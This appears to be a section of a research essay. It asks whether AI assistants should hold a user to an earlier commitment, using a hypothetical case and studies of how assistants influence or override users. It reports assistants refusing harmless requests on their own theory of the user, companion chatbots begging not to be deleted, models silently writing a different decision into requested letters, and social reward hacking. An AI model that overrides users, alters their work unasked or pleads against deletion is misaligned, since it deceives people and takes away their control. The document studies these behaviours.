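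This assistant never refuses users anything, and the intention it helps them keep is usually one they formed in the same work session. The trial therefore shows that an AI system can help people notice when they are drifting, which is useful but very different from enforcing a commitment against their wishes. In a separate test on recorded computer activity, the assistant correctly judged whether people were on task 87.8% of the time. An error rate of about one in eight is tolerable when a user can dismiss the message, but it would be much too high for an assistant that blocked payments.

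### People who kept their values

Hardly anyone in these trials seems to have deeply changed their values. The savers wanted to save, the smokers wanted to stop smoking, and the YouTube users had said beforehand that they wanted to watch differently, but temptation got in their way. The psychiatric patients faced crises that usually pass, and most could expect to be well enough afterwards to say what they thought of their treatment.

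Nadia is in a similar position when manic, and the trials give some indirect support for holding her to her instruction until she recovers. The crisis-plan trials included patients like her but used plans that were not binding, while the savings and smoking trials used binding commitments with people who were not manic. No participant in any of these trials had a house sale blocked during a manic episode and then said, a month later, whether that had been right.

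The trials provide little evidence about coached Nadia. She is not struggling, as the smokers were, to do what she still wants, and she will not recover her old attachment when a crisis ends. The good results of the smoking contract give no reason to expect her to benefit from being held to a wish she has lost.

Researchers could get closer to her case by asking people to make commitments, giving half of them a year of coaching, and then holding some of those who changed their minds to their commitments while releasing the others. That would show how often coaching weakens a commitment, and what people lose by being held or released. But the researchers would have to choose a measure of success. Asking participants at the end whether they were glad to have been held or released would rely on their later selves, whose answers the coaching had helped to shape, while counting how many commitments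 survived would favor their earlier selves before the trial began.

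## How AI assistants change users and treat their reversals

A year of coaching is much longer than most experiments on how people respond to computers. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025), in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, point out that much of what researchers know comes from single sessions, and that one-off tests of political persuasion may underestimate what an AI system could do over a long relationship. Such tests make Nadia's change of heart plausible, but we cannot infer from them how likely it is or how long it would last.

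### Changes in beliefs and attachments

A short exchange with an AI system can change someone's opinions. Yang describes research in which writing with an opinionated AI assistant shifted both the views people expressed in their text and their attitudes afterwards. Yang also cites a 2024 paper by Costello, Pennycook and Rand on durably reducing belief in conspiracy theories through conversations with AI. A 2025 meta-analysis by Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel found that results differ a lot between studies, so an average effect would be a poor guide to what a daily coach could do.

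Most of this research is about what people think is true or which side of an issue they favor. Someone who gives up a conspiracy theory may still want everything they wanted before. Nadia still believes much the same things about the house, but she no longer cares about it.

Research on AI companions is closer to her case, because a person who becomes attached to a companion has started to care about something new. Kirk and colleagues retell a blogger's account of falling in love with a chatbot without wanting or expecting to. Other users have described heartbreak when a company changed its rules on sexual content, and grief when a service closed down. But people who write about such feelings may be unusual. Loneliness often comes before a strong attachment to AI, so it is hard to tell how much the companion changed the user. None of these studies shows that an assistant lastingly changed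 what a person values.

### One week of conversations with Claude

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for harmful influence in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. It calls a person disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgments do not reflect her own values, or her actions go against those values. The researchers could rarely tell someone's values from a transcript, so they mainly measured the potential for these distortions. Language models rated each conversation, and the researchers worked from the ratings and summaries that protected users' privacy.

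| Distortion | What counts as severe potential | Conversations with severe potential | Conversations with signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | Claude confirms a delusion or makes things up | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgments | The user systematically leaves moral judgments to Claude | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | None detected |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | 0.018% |

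(The last column also counts conversations with only moderate potential.)

These rates are low, but Sharma and colleagues calculate that an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, the category Nadia's coaching belongs to, compared with under 1% of those about software.

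The exact figures are somewhat uncertain. In a check against human ratings, over 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of the human's, but the scale has only four levels. If the model wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those errors would account for about two thirds of the 0.076%. Sharma and colleagues also think they probably undercounted the distortions that really happened, because a user who regrets following Claude's advice may never come back to say so.

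The missing cases of distorted values are the most relevant to Nadia. The researchers looked for remarks that reveal a distortion, such as regret or resentment. Some users had sent messages that Claude drafted and later wrote things like "it wasn't me". This method can find people who acted against values they still hold, but someone whose values have changed has no reason to express regret. In the last week of her coaching, Nadia would have looked like a contented user asking about flats. The researchers also had to treat each conversation separately, so they could not have compared what she said in January and December.

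More worryingly, Sharma and colleagues found that users who rated conversations gave a thumbs-up more often than average to those with moderate or severe potential for distortion. They also tested a preference model, which companies use in training to predict the answers people will like. Although it was trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers, it sometimes preferred the more disempowering one. The ratings reflect what users thought at the time, and some users may like to defer. But a coach trained on such ratings could learn to take over Nadia's judgment because she enjoyed it.

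Among conversations that users submitted as feedback, moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues do not know why. Different people may have started submitting feedback, or users may have come to trust AI more.

### Tests of steering and deferral

Other research uses language models to simulate users. In *HUMANAGENCYBENCH*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on six behaviors that they think support people's ability to shape their own future. Each model answered 500 simulated requests for each behavior. OpenAI's o3 then scored the answers by deducting points for faults, so a faultless answer scores 100%.

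One set of requests tests whether models manipulate users' values. The simulated user has an unconventional value, such as a fondness for palindromic numbers, and has to choose between honoring it and getting something most people want, such as money. A model loses points if it steers the user toward the more popular option. The average score was 41.6%, with Meta's models highest at 56.2% and Anthropic's lowest at 23.3%.

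Before the coaching, Nadia was a little like these users, because she cared more about a house than about its price. An assistant that kept bringing up the price would be doing what this test penalizes. The scores may exaggerate the problem, because when Sturgeon and colleagues read samples of the answers, they found that models generally accepted strange values. The test also involved no real people, so it can't show whether what models write changes anyone.

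Another set of requests tests whether models leave important decisions to the user. The simulated user asks the model to make a major life decision, promises to act on the answer, and explains why the model should decide, for instance because the user is under stress. Anthropic's models scored highest, at 60.7%, while OpenAI's averaged 21.2% and one of them, GPT-4.1, scored 3.5%. Models typically expressed hesitation and then recommended something anyway. The scores describe the answers fairly reliably, since o3 agreed well with human raters on this set. All the models date from before September 2025, so newer ones may score differently.

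A developer could therefore do well at leaving decisions to users but badly at leaving their values alone. Neither test covers a user who has already decided and wants help sticking to the decision. If Nadia's assistant refused to help her sell, it would be enforcing a decision she made herself, though it might seem to be taking an important decision away from her.

### Present and future selves

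Kirk and colleagues worry about the same kind of gradual influence. They use "socioaffective alignment" to mean making an AI system serve people's goals when the system and its user influence each other over time. The main danger they describe is social reward hacking, in which an AI system uses social cues to shape what a person wants, and gains longer conversations or better ratings in ways that harm the person's well-being. This can happen without anyone intending it, for example if an assistant learns from its training that Nadia stays longer when it asks about her childhood.

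Kirk and colleagues also describe several dilemmas within a single person, such as whether an assistant should give people what they want now or challenge them for their long-term benefit. They suggest that an assistant could deliberately make some help harder to get, so that people keep their own skills. It could also offer evidence and sound arguments for changing a habit, if the user wants that. They leave open how much weight future well-being should get.

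This fits Alice and her fast food quite well, since she will probably still want to be healthy in ten years. It fits coached Nadia less well. Her present self wants to sell, her future self will probably be glad she did, and only her past self objects. To challenge her for her long-term benefit, the assistant would have to know that keeping the house is better for her, which is what her past and present selves disagree about.

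Another of their dilemmas, closer to Nadia's situation, is how people can keep making their own choices within a relationship that continually reshapes their preferences. People accept advice more readily from someone they feel close to, so the assistant's influence on Nadia may grow as she becomes less inclined to question it.

### When a user changes course

An assistant that remembers its users can also make the opposite mistake and treat them as the people they used to be. Yang calls this relational schema lock-in. It happens when an assistant builds up an understanding of a user from their history together and lets that understanding override the user's current instruction, without the user's authorization. (Unlike Carroll and colleagues' reward lock-in, it leaves the person's preferences free to change, but the assistant doesn't go along.)

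Yang first searched Reddit, Hacker News, app reviews and the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu for reports of assistants resisting their users, and kept 118. In one, a user asked for one more image and said it would be the last attempt. The assistant listed the pictures it had already made that day, noted that the user had announced several "final" attempts before, and refused to help with what it called procrastination. Another assistant cited a remark about poor sleep when it refused an unrelated technical request. Some companion chatbots begged users not to delete them, and some role-playing systems wrote that a user's character had stayed after the user had decided to leave.

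One reported case resembles Nadia's original request. A programmer who wanted to learn software design told an assistant at the start of a project not to write complete code. When the programmer later asked for a complete class (a self-contained piece of a program), the assistant refused because of the earlier rule, and the programmer was delighted.

People post about what surprises or annoys them, so we can't judge from these reports how common any of this is. Yang therefore set up the conflict in a second study. Six models each advised a simulated executive who had removed a senior technical employee, Alex, four months earlier. Over ten rounds of conversation, the executive either stood by the decision, wavered but kept returning to it, or came to regret it. The executive then reversed course without giving a reason. Executives who had stood by the decision or wavered asked for an email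 offering Alex full reinstatement, while those who had come to regret it asked for an announcement that the company would look for someone else. Yang ran each model through each of the three histories 15 times.

In Yang's second scenario, a founder discussed taking a company public, decided during the conversation to keep it private, and asked for an email telling the board. A model could write the email as asked, withhold it, or write one that replaced the decision with something else, such as a pause.

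| Model | Alex: wrote the text (of 45) | Alex: texts with unrequested changes | Founder: carried out the decision (of 15) | Founder: replaced it | Founder: withheld the email |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4 | 3 of 4 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 26 | 9 of 26 | 0 | 1 | 14 |
| GLM-5 | 34 | 13 of 34 | 7 | 8 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 44 | 29 of 44 | 1 | 3 | 11 |
| Gemini 3.1-Pro | 44 | 8 of 44 | 1 | 11 | 3 |
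| GPT-5.5 (GPT-5.4 for the founder) | 45 | 9 of 45 | 0 | 13 | 2 |
| Total | 197 of 270 | 71 of 197 | 9 of 90 | 36 | 45 |

Yang gave the requests about Alex to five of the models with no earlier conversation (Gemini was no longer available), and they wrote the text all 130 times. The resistance therefore came from the earlier conversation, not from a general objection to such letters. Yang reports no such comparison for the founder's email, so it is less certain that the conversation history explains those results.

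When Claude resisted, it mostly held the text back and asked the executive to explain or think again, usually quoting the executive's own earlier words. It did this in 38 cases and refused outright in only three. Schrage's charter would have an agent ask much the same question before a major decision, but there the user has agreed to be asked. Kimi mostly refused outright. It also wrote fewer letters for the executive who had wavered (4 of 15) than for the one who had never doubted (8 of 15). These are small numbers, but the pattern is unfortunate if it holds up, because someone who has had doubts for a while has probably thought more about changing course than someone who never had any.

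DeepSeek almost always wrote the text, but it often added an apology or self-blame the executive had not asked for. It changed 28 of its 29 letters reinstating Alex but only one of its 15 announcements about looking for someone else. In the founder scenario, GPT-5.4 never produced a faithful email. Anyone who only checked whether these models had completed the task would have rated them highly.

After the requests about Alex, the executive asked each model whether there was anything else worth hearing. In 268 of 270 cases the model took a position based on the earlier conversation, including GPT-5.5, which had written every text without objecting. A model can therefore retain a person's earlier views and mention them when asked, without using them to obstruct that person. Developers keep updating their models, so the ranking may soon be out of date, but it shows that having a memory does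 not inevitably lead to the behavior.

### Open resistance and silent substitution

Yang's third study tested how these responses affect people. In an online experiment, 360 American adults imagined managing a $10,000 investment in a startup. Each worked with an AI assistant to write a letter urging other investors to join, then sent it. Sixteen days later in the story, the lead investor withdrew $6,000. All participants then chose to withdraw completely and told the assistant to write a letter canceling the investment.

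Depending on the group, the assistant then wrote the letter, resisted openly, asked whether the participant wanted to hear its view first, or silently substituted a letter that only suspended the investment. The open resistance took three forms: the assistant reopened the question by citing the participant's own main reason for investing, reopened it without citing anything specific, or bluntly opposed going ahead. Yang's team had written all of the assistant's replies in advance.

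| Assistant's response | Sent a cancellation | Sent a suspension | Sent nothing | Finally said they wanted to suspend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the letter | 88% | 0% | 12% | 43% |
| Cited the participant's own reason | 47% | 0% | 53% | 65% |
| Reopened the question in general terms | 55% | 0% | 45% | 57% |
| Asked permission to give its view | 61% | 0% | 39% | 57% |
| Bluntly opposed going ahead | 60% | 0% | 40% | 60% |
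| Substituted a letter | 12% | 75% | 13% | 70% |

The assistant's open resistance stopped many people from sending anything, although they only had to repeat the instruction to get the letter. It is unclear whether this harmed them. Even in the group whose assistant complied, 43% eventually said they would rather suspend the investment, so many participants were not firmly committed to canceling. Some of those who sent nothing may have been glad of the pause.

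Silent substitution hardly affected whether people sent a letter, but it changed which decision the letter carried out. The screen showed the full text without marking the change, and 45 of 60 people sent it. Afterwards, 11 of the 45 said they wanted to cancel, which their letter did not do. Participants in this group rated the assistant as no more inclined to question their decision or change their minds than did participants whose assistant had complied, whereas people in the other groups noticed the pressure.

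The remaining 34 said that they wanted to suspend the investment. Most people ended up wanting what they got, but this is a weak defense of the substitution, because Yang asked them only after they had sent the letter. They may have read it and agreed, or they may have missed the change and then adjusted their answer to fit what they had done. Their approval has the same weakness as Nadia's gladness about the coaching, because the assistant may have produced it.

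Suppose Nadia tells her assistant to accept an offer on the house. If it refuses because she once told it not to accept, she knows that the offer is still unanswered. She can argue, cancel the old instruction or ring the estate agent herself. But suppose it drafts an email telling the buyer that she is very interested but would like to wait until spring, and she approves it between two meetings. The buyer will believe her, and she will lose the sale, or at least some time, with no reason to look for the cause. An open refusal also interferes with what she can do, but it treats her as someone who can answer back, whereas the email makes a decision she rejected and presents it as hers.

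This applies even if she authorized the assistant to resist her, because her request that it not help with a sale did not include misleading her or the buyer.

### Why authorization matters

The assistant that withheld the programmer's code and the one that refused to make another image both turned down a harmless request because of something in the past. But the first was following a rule the programmer had set, while the second was acting on its own theory that its user was procrastinating. The theory may have been right, but nobody had asked the assistant to do anything about it.

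An explicit instruction is also easier to check and to cancel. Nadia can look up what she said about the house, and her friend can judge whether it covers renting. Neither can look up an impression the assistant has formed from thousands of messages. To override it, Nadia would have to persuade the assistant that it was wrong about her, which is a strange condition for sending an email.

Such an impression would also not reliably protect her earlier self. The models in Yang's second study had helped build the positions they later defended. After a year of coaching, the assistant would see Nadia as ready to move. If she then decided to keep the house, an assistant prone to lock-in might resist that too, and quote her own remarks from the autumn.

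Yang concludes that an assistant should normally follow a permissible current instruction even when it conflicts with the assistant's picture of the user. The assistant may ask whether the change is intentional. However, requesting permission to comment reduced the number of letters sent about as much as blunt opposition did, so Yang would reserve the question for sufficiently important decisions, and selling a house surely qualifies.

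Nadia's authorization lets the assistant answer the complaint that it is imposing its own idea of who she is, an answer it would not have without authorization, however well it knew her. But authorization does not settle which of her instructions the assistant should follow, because it comes from her earlier self and, like the order Parfit's general gave, cannot make itself binding.

None of Yang's studies tested what happens when a person clearly asks to be bound and then changes deeply. The executive and the investors never asked anyone to hold them to their first decision, and the investors changed course because someone else withdrew money. Even the blunt assistant gave in when they repeated themselves, so the experiment also did not show how people react to a refusal that stands. The programmer did ask for a rule, but seems to have been briefly tempted by a shortcut while still wanting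 to learn. Researchers could easily add a group that asks to be bound at the start, but a deep change is harder to arrange in a study that takes about 16 minutes.

### OpenAI's published rules

Developers influence how assistants handle such conflicts partly by writing down how assistants should behave. Sharma and colleagues mention that companies now often train models on examples generated from a written specification or constitution, as well as on people's ratings. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is one such document. One risk it covers is that an assistant pursues the wrong goal, for instance by deleting all of a user's files when asked to clean up the desktop. Its remedy is for the assistant to follow the chain of command carefully.

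The chain of command in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* ranks instructions by source, from highest to lowest, as root, system, developer, user and guideline. Root rules are OpenAI's own, and nobody can override them in a conversation. Developers are the businesses and programmers who build products on the model. Guidelines are the defaults that are easiest to override.

Nadia's "never" and her request to sell both come from a user, so this ranking puts them at the same level. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the February 2025 version, ranks explicit instructions above implicit ones within a level, and then later instructions above earlier ones. Both of Nadia's instructions are explicit, so under this rule the later one takes precedence and the assistant should help her sell. The tie-breaker makes sense for everyday requests, where people often correct themselves. But applied mechanically,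 it would let a later request override any commitment a user makes, even if the user made that request during a manic episode.

In September 2025, OpenAI added principles saying that an assistant acting for a user should stay within a scope of autonomy they have agreed on. It should also disclose and minimize irreversible actions, and prefer reversible ones. These principles support a pause, a valuation or a year's rental before a sale. They help less in deciding whether to sell at all, because Nadia excluded a sale from the agreed scope and is now asking to put it back.

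OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that models should follow the chain of command instead of judging for themselves which instructions are good for society, because OpenAI values "human autonomy and intellectual freedom" and does not want to rule on morality so broadly. That is a reason for the assistant not to replace Nadia's judgment with its own. But she exercised her autonomy both when she gave the instruction and now, when she asks to sell.

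The rules on long-term well-being mostly concern how an assistant treats people while they use it. OpenAI says it intends to optimize its models' answers for the user's benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit the user. This promise resembles the duty of loyalty that Lange wants the law to impose, but it is voluntary. A root rule added in October 2025 discourages behavior that could make people isolated or emotionally reliant on the assistant. The same update extended the guidance on self-harm to signs of mania. A model should acknowledge the person's feelings without reinforcing ungrounded or potentially harmful ideas. It should therefore not encourage Nadia's business plan while she is manic, but the published summary of the update does not specify whether it should also decline to help her pay for it.

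OpenAI's notes on its changes to the Spec between September 2025 and August 2026 also do not mention users who ask an assistant to hold them to an earlier choice, or what should happen if the assistant helped change someone's mind. OpenAI does list "tracking intent over time" among the skills that will matter more as its systems become more autonomous, but it doubts that explicit rules can capture all such skills. OpenAI also says its models do not yet follow the Spec perfectly. The Spec does not govern the whole product, either. Memory is a separate feature, and if it did not retrieve Nadia's old instruction, the model would have nothing to weigh against her request.

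Developers' instructions outrank users', so a company could make a commitment hold by offering a service that instructs the model to wait two months before helping with any sale the user has ruled out in advance. Nadia would choose the service while she still wanted to keep the house, and the model could refuse her later request without breaking the chain of command, as long as no higher rule forbade the refusal. The company would control how long the delay lasts and who can end it early, so Nadia would need to know those terms before she signed up.
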